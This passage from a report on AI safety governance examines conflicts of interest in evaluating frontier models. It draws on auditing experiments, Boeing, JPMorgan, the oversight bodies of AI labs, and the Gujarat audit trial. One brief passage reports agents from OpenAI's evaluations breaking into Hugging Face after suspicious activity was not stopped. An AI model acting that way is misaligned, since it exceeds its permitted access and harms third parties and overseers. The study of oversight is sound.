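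| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes people too sympathetic | An embedded evaluator has worked beside the same team for a year and likes them |
| Intimidation | Pressure deters people from acting objectively | A manager hints that access to the next model depends on a "constructive" report |

Of the five threats to independence, only self-interest clearly involves something to gain. A non-profit evaluator can refuse all payment and still face threats from self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. Familiarity is especially hard to avoid when evaluators are embedded in a company, because working closely with staff teaches them how the company works but also makes them fond of the people they are judging.

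One relationship can create several threats at once, as Dhillon points out in a guide to the Australian version of the code. The engineer in the table may also hold shares, be fond of the team manager, and have promised customers that the step works.

### Four test cases

Suppose a safety researcher earns $400,000 a year and holds $2 million in unsold shares of her employer. If a bad finding would cut the share price by a tenth, she would lose $200,000, or six months' pay, so she has a conflict of interest even if she is honest. Its severity depends partly on how much discretion she has, a factor Thompson lists alongside the size of the gain and the length of the relationship. She has little room to shade the result if she runs a script that counts deletions against a fixed limit, but a lot if she decides whether a weapons plan that scored 3 out of 10 for feasibility is poor enough to be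 reassuring.

A founder who approves a launch is the most severe of these cases. The founder's shares and reputation may each be worth billions. The founder has probably also approved the design and praised the model in public, which adds conflicts from self-review and advocacy. Thompson considers a conflict more serious when the decision affects more people and when fewer independent colleagues can review it, and both apply here.

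An evaluator who hopes to work for the developer has a conflict of interest once that hope is realistic, even if they have received nothing and there is no offer, because professional advancement is also a secondary interest. Only the evaluator knows about the hope, so rules have to rely on things that others can observe, such as job interviews. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit work, in either direction. These would make a job with the developer less tempting without anyone having to detect the evaluator's hope.

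A rival company that agrees to act as a reviewer has a conflict of interest because it gains if the finding is bad, and the definition doesn't require the secondary interest to favour the developer. A rival that only publishes criticism is harder to classify. It has an obvious interest, but nobody has asked it to be impartial, so the interest doesn't conflict with any duty. Its findings may still be useful when others can check them, as with a prompt that gets past a filter, but its opinion that the developer's overall risk is "high" deserves much less weight.

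### The argument against letting developers judge alone

Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how this has worked in other industries. The argument behind that scepticism has three premises:

1. Deciding whether a frontier model is safe enough takes judgement as well as measurement.
2. A developer's interests tend to bend its judgement.
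3. The people whom the model could harm can't check the result.

The conclusion that the developer shouldn't be the only judge also depends on the moral premise that people who bear a risk deserve good grounds for trusting whoever assesses it. Lo and Field make the same demand of doctors when they write that trust must rest on reasonable expectations.

Expertise is a strong reason for the developer's staff to supply and explain evidence, but a weaker reason for them to give the final verdict alone. A defender of self-assessment can agree that the decision takes judgement and argue that the people with the most expertise, who work for the developer, should therefore make it. Thompson considers a similar case in medicine, where a scientist who discovered and patented a treatment may be the only person who can help design a valid trial of it. Thompson would limit the scientist's role, so that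 the patent holder might advise on dosage but not lead the trial.

The second premise offends people because many staff care about safety and may have joined the company for that reason. Lo and Field reply that calling something a conflict is a judgement about the situation, not the professional in it. Good intentions also protect people less than they seem to. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) describe "moral seduction", in which professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts have compromised them. Caring about safety could even make this worse at an AI company, because someone who believes that the most careful developer must stay ahead of careless ones has a moral reason, as well as a commercial one, to approve every launch.

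Reputation can sometimes make public checking unnecessary, as critics of the third premise argue, but only if people eventually learn whether a developer's judgment was good. The critics' reasoning is that a developer that judges badly will lose its reputation. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied advisers with reputations to protect and concluded that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But while a restaurant's customers can judge the food the same night, years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that a low risk rating was right.

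Reputation can fail as a safeguard even in businesses that depend on it, and the Enron case shows that it can fail among several groups of professionals at once. According to Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, the energy company overstated its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to correct or expose this. Less than a month before Enron filed for bankruptcy in 2001, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still rated its shares "Buy" or "Strong Buy". One case can't show how often reputation works.

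*Liability* is the other possible substitute for checking. If developers must pay for the harm they cause, they have reason to judge carefully, but they can't lose more than they own. Suppose a founder has a stake worth $5 billion. Launching now, instead of after another six months of tests, would add $100 million to its value but bring a 1% chance of a disaster that wipes out the stake and does $100 billion of damage to other people. The founder's expected loss is $50 million, so launching looks profitable, even though the expected damage to everyone else is $1 billion. Insurance and larger penalties would narrow the gap, but a court also has to trace the harm to the model, and it can only do so after the harm has happened.

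The argument is weaker where a premise fails. For example, an outsider can check whether a backup restores a database, so the developer's own report of that test needs less scrutiny than the developer's rating of catastrophic risk. Researchers can test the second premise most directly.

### Experiments on partisan roles

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five hypothetical cases to 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms. The accounting rules didn't settle any of the cases. Half the auditors read that the company in the case had hired them, and half read that they worked for an outside investor. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

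The auditors didn't have to justify themselves to the imaginary client, and they had reason to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". Still, the evidence is modest. A gap that size would arise by chance about 4% of the time, and a related difference in how the auditors valued items in the accounts wasn't statistically significant.

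In the second experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company for sale. The agents first advised their clients openly. Each agent then wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see, with a $3 bonus for coming within $3 million of the $14 million that a panel of experts had chosen. Although the bonus gave agents a reason to be impartial, sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

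The agents knew that their roles had affected their estimates, but not by how much. Sellers' agents thought their estimates were about $0.9 million too high, and buyers' agents thought theirs were about $0.1 million too low. Together, these amounts accounted for about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap between the two groups.

Moore and colleagues had expected pay to affect agents' valuations more than it did. Some agents earned a flat fee, some shared in their client's result, and some hoped that the client would reward them with future business. These differences had no significant effect on the private valuations. In a third experiment, with another 112 people, every agent earned a flat fee, and the researchers varied how well agents knew their clients. Sellers' agents still gave valuations about $5 million higher than buyers' agents did, and agents who never met their clients were not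 significantly less biased. But each combination of role and pay, or role and closeness, had only about nine agents, so the experiments could easily have missed moderate effects.

Field evidence points the same way, though the effect may be smaller outside the laboratory. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 people at four international debating competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters were more likely to believe facts that helped their side, and more confident that their side would win debates in other rooms. Neither an hour of hearing the opposing case nor a rise in the prize for accurate answers from €5 to €50 removed the effect. The average effect was about a fifth of what laboratory studies had found. More experienced debaters distorted the facts less, but were just as overconfident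 in their side.

Forensic experts are closer to the position of a paid reviewer. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, researchers paid 108 psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files, and deceived some into thinking they worked for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to give higher risk scores. Both scoring systems were standard and well researched, yet the largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which is big for a study of this kind. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, when the researchers later asked who was most vulnerable to this bias, public-sector experts named private practitioners and older experts named younger ones.

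None of these people worked for an AI company, and their roles lasted from minutes to days. An employee can stay in a role for years, own shares in the company and have friends there.

### Experiments on disclosure

Disclosure is the most popular remedy for conflicts because it is easy and lets everyone keep their role. In theory, readers who know about an interest can adjust for it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether they do.

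Cain's dissertation describes a version with 147 students. Some were estimators, who saw a jar of coins from about three feet away for ten seconds and earned more for guessing its value accurately. Others were advisers, who examined the jar closely and suggested a value. The jars held $18.16 on average. In one condition, advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and estimators learned this in only one of those two.

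| Condition | Average advice | Average estimate | Average error | Estimator's pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| Conflict, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| Conflict, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

With disclosure, advisers raised their suggestions by another $4. The gap between advice and estimate grew by only about $2.50, so estimators didn't discount the advice enough to offset the increase. The average estimate with disclosure was close to the true value only because guesses that were far too high and far too low cancelled out. The increase in estimators' errors was statistically significant, but the drop in their pay narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

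The experiment was flawed because even advisers without a conflict underestimated the jars, which made some exaggerated advice more accurate. A second experiment used houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, and those with a hidden conflict suggested $236,000. Advisers who had to write out their conflict by hand, directly below their suggestion, suggested $255,000.

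Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) suggest in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* that advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount their advice. Advisers may also feel that the warning gives them moral permission to be selfish.

FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one direct replication of the 2011 paper and counts it as a success. In that replication, Sunita Sah also found that advisers exaggerated more after disclosure, but found little or no support for most of the effects on the people they advised. When Sah pooled the results with the original study's, those people did end up financially worse off, but the finding about advisers is still better supported.

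Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure of a conflict of interest can reduce bias when advisers think the norm is to put clients first. It typically did so among real financial and medical advisers. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that experiments in which disclosure has good results often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Their objection applies well to AI developers, whose assessors mostly believe what they write. The field probably has no norm as settled as "patients first", so Sah's more hopeful result may not carry over.

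Expert readers don't necessarily do better than students. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial at a medical journal, with 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts, in which only some reviewers saw the authors' disclosures. Even for papers with declared conflicts, reviewers who saw the disclosure gave an average quality rating of 2.96 out of 5 and those who didn't gave 2.85, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewers said that conflicts were important and believed that they could correct for them. The conflicted papers may have been as good as the rest, leaving nothing to correct, but there was no sign in the trial that disclosure changed anybody's mind.

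Laws on drug companies' payments to doctors have had mixed results. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* summarises research finding that a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, both branded and generic. A federal law had little effect on average payments but led companies to pay larger sums to fewer doctors.

### Which remedies the evidence favours

Thompson sorts the remedies into disclosure, management and prohibition, and wants stricter remedies for more severe conflicts. He says management and prohibition depend on disclosure, because nobody can manage or forbid an interest they don't know about. The most useful disclosure may therefore be to someone who can reassign the work. Telling readers of a published risk report that the developer profits from the model gives them no new information and no way to correct for that interest.

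Removing the interest is better where possible. The safety researcher could sell her shares, and the company could stop tying assessors' bonuses to launch dates. Thompson lists a blind trust as an option, but it would help her less than it would help an investor with a varied portfolio, because she would know what was in it until the trustee sold. Removing the money isn't enough by itself. In Moore and colleagues' experiments, agents on a flat fee still favoured their clients. Nor can a founder realistically give up every interest in the company.

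The evidence best supports separating roles, so that people who argue for a launch don't also judge its safety, though this is an inference because none of these experiments compared the remedies with one another. The private valuations show how hard it is to set aside one role when performing the other, even with a bonus for succeeding. The forensic experts' results suggest that separating roles has a limit. The experts hadn't argued for either side, yet their scores shifted according to which side they thought had hired them. If a company moves the safety verdict to another department, the same employer still pays both the people who argue for the launch and the people who judge its safety.

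## Oversight inside the company that builds the product

A developer's safety staff will always depend on their employer, but the developer can decide who judges a model, whom they report to, how they are paid and what happens when they object. Banks and aircraft makers have worked under rules on these points for years. Some of those rules failed badly, and the failures show what to look for in AI developers' arrangements.

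### Keeping builders and judges apart

The person who owns a risk shouldn't also estimate it. In entry R-014, P. Lindqvist owns the risk that the coding agent deletes a live database. If she also sets the likelihood, she can bring the risk within tolerance just by lowering her estimate. A separate assessor should estimate the risk, and Lindqvist should decide how to respond to it. The assessor shouldn't report to Lindqvist, because she would then write the assessor's performance reviews.

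The *three lines model*, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors, applies the same idea to a whole company.

| Line | Job | At a coding-agent company |
|---|---|---|
| First | Build and run the product, and manage its risks | Engineers build the confirmation step, and Lindqvist decides which permissions the agent gets |
| Second | Set methods, monitor risks and challenge the builders | A risk team attacks the confirmation step and estimates how many deletions get past it |
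| Third | Check that the other two do their jobs, and tell the board | An internal auditor checks that the tests took place and that someone acted on the results |

AI safety teams fit this scheme awkwardly because the researcher who best understands a filter is often the one who designed it, and a small company may have nobody else who can test it. The designer can explain how the filter works, but someone else should try to break it so that the company isn't relying on self-review.

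Assessors also need a way to reach the board without going through the managers responsible for the launch. If the head of the risk team can reach the directors only through the product chief, the directors will hear the product chief's version. Regular private meetings work better than a right to request one, because asking for a special meeting implies an accusation. The board should also control the chief auditor's appointment, pay and dismissal.

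*Recusal* means stepping aside from a decision in which one has a stake. It works when one member of a four-director committee sits on the board of a customer, because the other three can still vote. A founder whose fortune depends on every launch would have to step aside every time, so the company needs to give launch decisions permanently to someone else.

Pay can undermine an assessor's independence. Suppose she gets a $50,000 bonus if a model launches by 30 June, and in mid-June she finds a problem that needs three more weeks of tests. If she asks for the tests, she loses the bonus. If the company instead pays the same bonus for a thorough assessment, whatever its conclusion, she loses nothing by asking. Paying her for each flaw she finds would work poorly, because it would reward her for filling the register with trivial ones.

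### What an internal auditor could add

Schuett (2023) argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI developers should set up internal audit teams. Dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed, and developers didn't seem to follow best practice in governing risk. Auditors would examine whether the company's methods for finding and controlling risks are adequate, give the board a more accurate picture, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. They wouldn't replace the people who test models.

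Internal audit might have shortened the eleven months in which Anthropic's biological weapons filters didn't cover contractors' conversations. An auditor who knows no biology can still send a test message through each channel and see whether the filter responds. A quarterly check would probably have found the gap within three months, if the contractors' channel had been on the list of channels to test.

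Schuett also warns that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on the auditors' ability to recognise bad practices. Capture seems the most serious problem, because an audit chief whom the chief executive can dismiss may avoid serious risks and examine minor matters such as expense claims instead. The shortage of skill is also hard to fix, because someone trained in accounting can confirm that a biology test took place without knowing whether it measured anything relevant.

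A later paper, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), discusses what auditors should examine besides the models themselves, how much technical information they should see, who should employ them and how often they should work. An outside firm is more independent than employees are, but hiring one gives more people access to secrets. Frequent audits keep up with new models but interrupt the people building them. A small permanent team, with outside specialists for the most serious risks, looks like a reasonable compromise. It could check things that change slowly, such as reporting lines, once a year, and check safeguards whenever the company changes them.

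### Boeing and the regulator's deputies

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises some manufacturers to set up units of their own employees, who certify on the agency's behalf that designs meet its rules. These employees know the aircraft well, but they have a conflict of interest because they work for the company that wants to sell it.

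Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both cases, a flight control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. It also had a financial reason to present the new aircraft as little different from the previous 737, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

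According to the final report of the House transportation committee's investigation (2020), a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and considered the outcome catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA. The committee also found cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA failed to pass on important information. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about what would happen if they reported it.

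The FAA also lacked accurate information about MCAS. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about the system, and many officials didn't know that Boeing had made it much more powerful during development. A regulator without this information can't tell which decisions are safe to delegate.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law kept delegation but changed the conditions:

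- The FAA must approve the individuals who act for it, and they must be able to talk to its staff directly.
- Managers who pressure or obstruct them face civil penalties.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including changes to systems such as MCAS.
- The FAA has to review new critical design features before it delegates any decisions about them.
- FAA employees can't get bonuses for meeting certification deadlines.

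The law also set up an expert panel, which reported on Boeing in February 2024, nearly five years after the second crash. It found that Boeing's reorganisation of the certification unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but hadn't removed them, particularly in decisions about salaries and the order of layoffs. These opportunities remained even though a regulator and Congress were watching. An AI company that only promises not to retaliate deserves less confidence, because a manager can punish an assessor through an ordinary pay review that nobody outside the company sees.

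### Bank models and effective challenge

Banks use statistical models to estimate risks such as a borrower defaulting. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another US regulator told banks, in guidance known as SR 11-7, to have these models validated by people who neither developed nor used them and had no stake in the result. Developers could do some of the validation if an independent party reviewed it critically. The aim was "effective challenge", which depends on the reviewers' incentives, their competence, and whether they have enough influence to get the bank to act on the faults they find.

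JPMorgan Chase had a separate model review group when one of its offices adopted a new model for estimating trading losses in January 2012. The model roughly halved the office's estimated risk. The office pressed for quick approval, and the reviewers gave it despite limited testing and problems they had noticed. The bank's own inquiry later found that a spreadsheet had divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the market look about half as volatile as it was. The model didn't cause the office's bad trades, which eventually lost more than $6 billion, but it made them look much safer.

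The reviewers at JPMorgan were formally independent, but to review effectively they would have needed more time, access to the spreadsheet in use rather than a description of it, and the authority to delay approval until the office fixed the known problems. AI assessors have a harder job, because a bank can compare predicted losses with actual ones every day, while nobody can check predictions that way for a catastrophe that has never happened. In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance that excludes generative AI.

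### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI (2024) announced a Safety and Security Committee that May. Its members were four directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five senior employees, among them the chief scientist and the heads of the teams whose work the committee would examine. This membership gave the committee little independence from management, and it could only make recommendations to the full board.

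Altman left the committee in September 2024, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*. The new chair was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the other three members were also directors from outside the company's management. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee and the full board could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. In an interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's remit goes beyond weapons and other catastrophes to "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including chatbots that damage people's mental health.

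In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its nonprofit parent kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have opposed the change. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) includes these conditions:

- The nonprofit's board appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
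- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee belongs to the nonprofit and can halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it.
- Its chair can't sit on the company's board, but can attend board meetings and see what the board sees.
- Within a year, at least one more director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.

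Delaware asked for the same two separate directors and for advance notice of significant governance changes, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The committee's power to override the thresholds is unusual, and it is valuable because the committee can act on dangers that the thresholds' writers didn't anticipate. But the committee comes in late, because under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework a group of the company's own leaders first recommends safeguards, the company's leadership then accepts or rejects them, and the committee oversees those decisions.

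The nonprofit also has a financial interest in the company. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that the nonprofit received a stake of about 26%, worth $130 billion at the time, while Microsoft, employees and other investors held the rest. If a launch raised the value of that stake by 1%, the nonprofit would gain $1.3 billion for its charitable work. A director who cares about the charity could find that gain hard to ignore, although the mission-only rule means it shouldn't affect a safety decision.

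Critics doubted from the start that the nonprofit would use its powers. Robert Weissman called its control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no sign that it had ever made the business follow its values. There is now some evidence that it does use its powers. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice, had caused other delays by asking for more data, and had met no pushback. The testimony appears in a review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticised the restructuring. The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why.

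The same review lists reasons for concern. Every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Two new directors ran companies that were substantial OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the part-time committee had its own staff.

A committee's lack of staff matters most when a problem starts inside the company. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". In July, agents from OpenAI's tests broke into Hugging Face. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the June activity. The committee has authority over development as well as release, but its four members depend on company briefings and can't stop a problem they haven't been told about.

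Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he writes that there is a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, isn't on track to make that risk acceptable. He adds technical knowledge, and he meets the attorneys general's condition as long as he stays off the company's board. METR grew out of a research centre that Christiano founded, so he would have good reason to recuse himself from decisions about METR's work at OpenAI.

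### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a single employee, shares the final decision on risk assessments with the chief executive. A named officer is easier to hold responsible than a committee. But Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, who have both held the post, are co-founders, so the officer, like the chief executive, has had a founder's financial interest in the decision.

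Anthropic's more original safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who own no Anthropic shares and choose their own successors. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said the trustees would elect a growing share of the directors, and eventually a majority. The trust can therefore change who supervises the chief executive, but it has no vote on a particular model. Replacing directors takes months, which may be too slow to affect a launch decision made in days. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so the trust's independence depends on shareholders not using that power.

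At Google DeepMind, the Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against the company's AI principles, and the AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from very capable systems. The 2025 version of DeepMind's safety framework listed both, along with a Google-wide compliance council, among the bodies that could approve the company's response when a model reached a dangerous level of capability. All three councils are part of management. Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns the laboratory outright, and no outside trustee or nonprofit has authority over it.

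| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the overseers? | The nonprofit's board | The company appoints the officer; trustees choose their successors and elect directors | Management |
| Who can stop a release? | The company's leaders, or the committee against their wishes | The chief executive and the officer; the board could overrule them | Management, advised by the councils |
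| Who holds equity? | The nonprofit, Microsoft, employees and investors | The officer and chief executive, as founders, with staff and investors; trustees hold none | Alphabet owns the laboratory; staff commonly receive Alphabet shares |

OpenAI has the strongest formal check on a single release, because a body outside the company's management can block it. Anthropic's trustees have the fewest financial conflicts of interest but the least direct power over a launch. Google DeepMind has the weakest formal separation, but its staff may have less at stake in any one model because Alphabet earns most of its money from other products.

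METR compared twelve safety frameworks in December 2025 and found some provision for accountability in all of them. This is a weak standard, because a framework can meet it by stating an intention to have oversight.

### What the EU code and California's law add

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to allocating responsibility for systemic risk. The code divides this responsibility into four roles, closely following the three lines model. Executives are responsible for managing the risks from the models they build. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work, and can't also run research or product development. A board committee or independent body provides oversight. An internal audit function or its equivalent provides assurance, with outside help where appropriate.

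Signatories must give each of these people enough staff, money and access to information. They must also promote a healthy risk culture, for example by setting incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and not retaliating against workers who take concerns about systemic risk to the authorities. A company that followed the code closely would avoid most of the problems in Boeing's certification unit. But the code is open to interpretation, and "internal audit or its equivalent" could mean a large department or one lawyer with too little time. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to show how the company meets the code, has a section on who is responsible for managing risk.

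SB 53 legally protects employees of frontier developers in California whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk.

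Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and officers and directors must see the reports at least quarterly, except any that accuse them. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This rule helps employees because the company usually holds the documents that show its motives.

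The protection may not cover an engineer on the product team who discovers a danger. The list of recipients also leaves out journalists and outside evaluators, although safety researchers now work with evaluators every week.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the end of September 2026. Korbak was METR's technical contact for the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, which Balesni also worked on. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

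An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). On 9 October the company added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

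The researchers gave their account in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). They deny leaking a story about a new, harder-to-monitor model design, and point out that the leak damaged their own work. The reasons they describe differ from person to person:

| | Reason, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
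|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR; told to him only verbally | Talking to METR was his job, and the company was still writing its policies during the investigation |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | The company gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she reported opening a sensitive message within minutes |
| Balesni | Putting safety before the company's near-term interests, in his own view | He removed sensitive details before sharing material, and kept his managers informed |

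Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a real rule selectively against people who annoy it. The public evidence doesn't show which happened here. OpenAI may have good reasons not to describe the misconduct, since doing so could reveal the sensitive information or expose the company to a lawsuit, but its silence also makes its account impossible to check.

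SB 53 might not help the researchers even if everything in their letter is true. They probably count as covered staff, but METR isn't on the law's list of recipients, and neither are the other companies with which Balesni was discussing limits on models that nobody can monitor. So the researchers would have to show that a report to a manager or an official contributed to the dismissals.

The effect on other employees depends on what they believe happened. Suppose five people notice a flaw in a model, and each has a 50% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is about 3%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 10%, the chance that nobody reports it rises to 59%. Korbak and colleagues say their former coworkers are already afraid to speak. Korbak's group has an interest in saying so, but a company that dismisses people without explaining why should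 expect the remaining employees to guess what could get them dismissed.

OpenAI could answer much of this without discussing the three in public. The committee could have a lawyer with no other work for OpenAI read the full file and publish a finding only on whether raising concerns or working with evaluators contributed to the dismissals. The company could also publish the rules that applied in September, with their dates, to show whether they were as clear as it says.

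The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to restrict outside auditors. Its agreements with four assessors in November suggest that it was still willing to work with them, though it granted narrower access than Altman had promised. Korbak and colleagues asked for written rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Evaluators need those rules as much as employees do, because an evaluator inside the company learns little if staff are afraid to answer questions.

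## Choosing and paying outside reviewers

Outside evaluators who work inside a company depend on its managers to invite them back. OpenAI chose its own assessors and Anthropic chose METR, and either company could choose someone else next year. Evaluators who charge also depend on the developer for income.

### Why a flat fee doesn't remove the pressure

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out any payment that depends on the outcome of the work. Apollo generally charges a fair market rate and takes no other grants or investments from the organisations it evaluates. A fee on those terms doesn't directly reward a favourable report, but the developer can still read the report before deciding whether to hire the reviewer again.

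Suppose a reviewer charges $500,000 for a yearly review and hopes to be renewed up to four times, with a 90% chance each time. If a harsh report cuts the chance of the next renewal to 50%, the reviewer loses about $690,000 in expected fees, more than the fee for the review itself. The developer doesn't have to threaten the reviewer, who can work this out alone.

The developer's choice of reviewer matters even if no reviewer gives in to pressure. Suppose ten firms would judge a model honestly, but only three, which use a laxer standard, would approve its safeguards. A firm drawn at random would approve them 30% of the time. A developer that knows the firms' reputations can hire one of the three and get approval every time, and readers will see an honest report by a competent firm.

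Credit ratings provide some evidence that the prospect of future business influences reviewers. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

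If an unpaid research group's reputation depends on studying the newest systems, losing access to the next model could hurt it more than losing a fee would.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing how companies choose and pay auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

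The system had strict rules on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify auditors for false reports. A team could take at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

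Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed an audit from a private firm. Random assignment put 233 plants in the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
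- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, typically about ten days later. The researchers called these visits *backchecks*.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

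The researchers also ran backchecks at some plants under the old system to measure false reporting there, without telling the auditors or using the results to set their pay. They found that 29% of readings at these plants falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, often just under it. Auditors in the new system were 23 percentage points less likely to report compliance falsely, a drop of about 80%.

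A separate survey about six months after the last audit found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from accurate reports because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The improvement remained when the researchers compared each auditor's reports under the two systems. The false reports therefore seem to have come mainly from the way plants hired and paid auditors rather than from a few dishonest firms.

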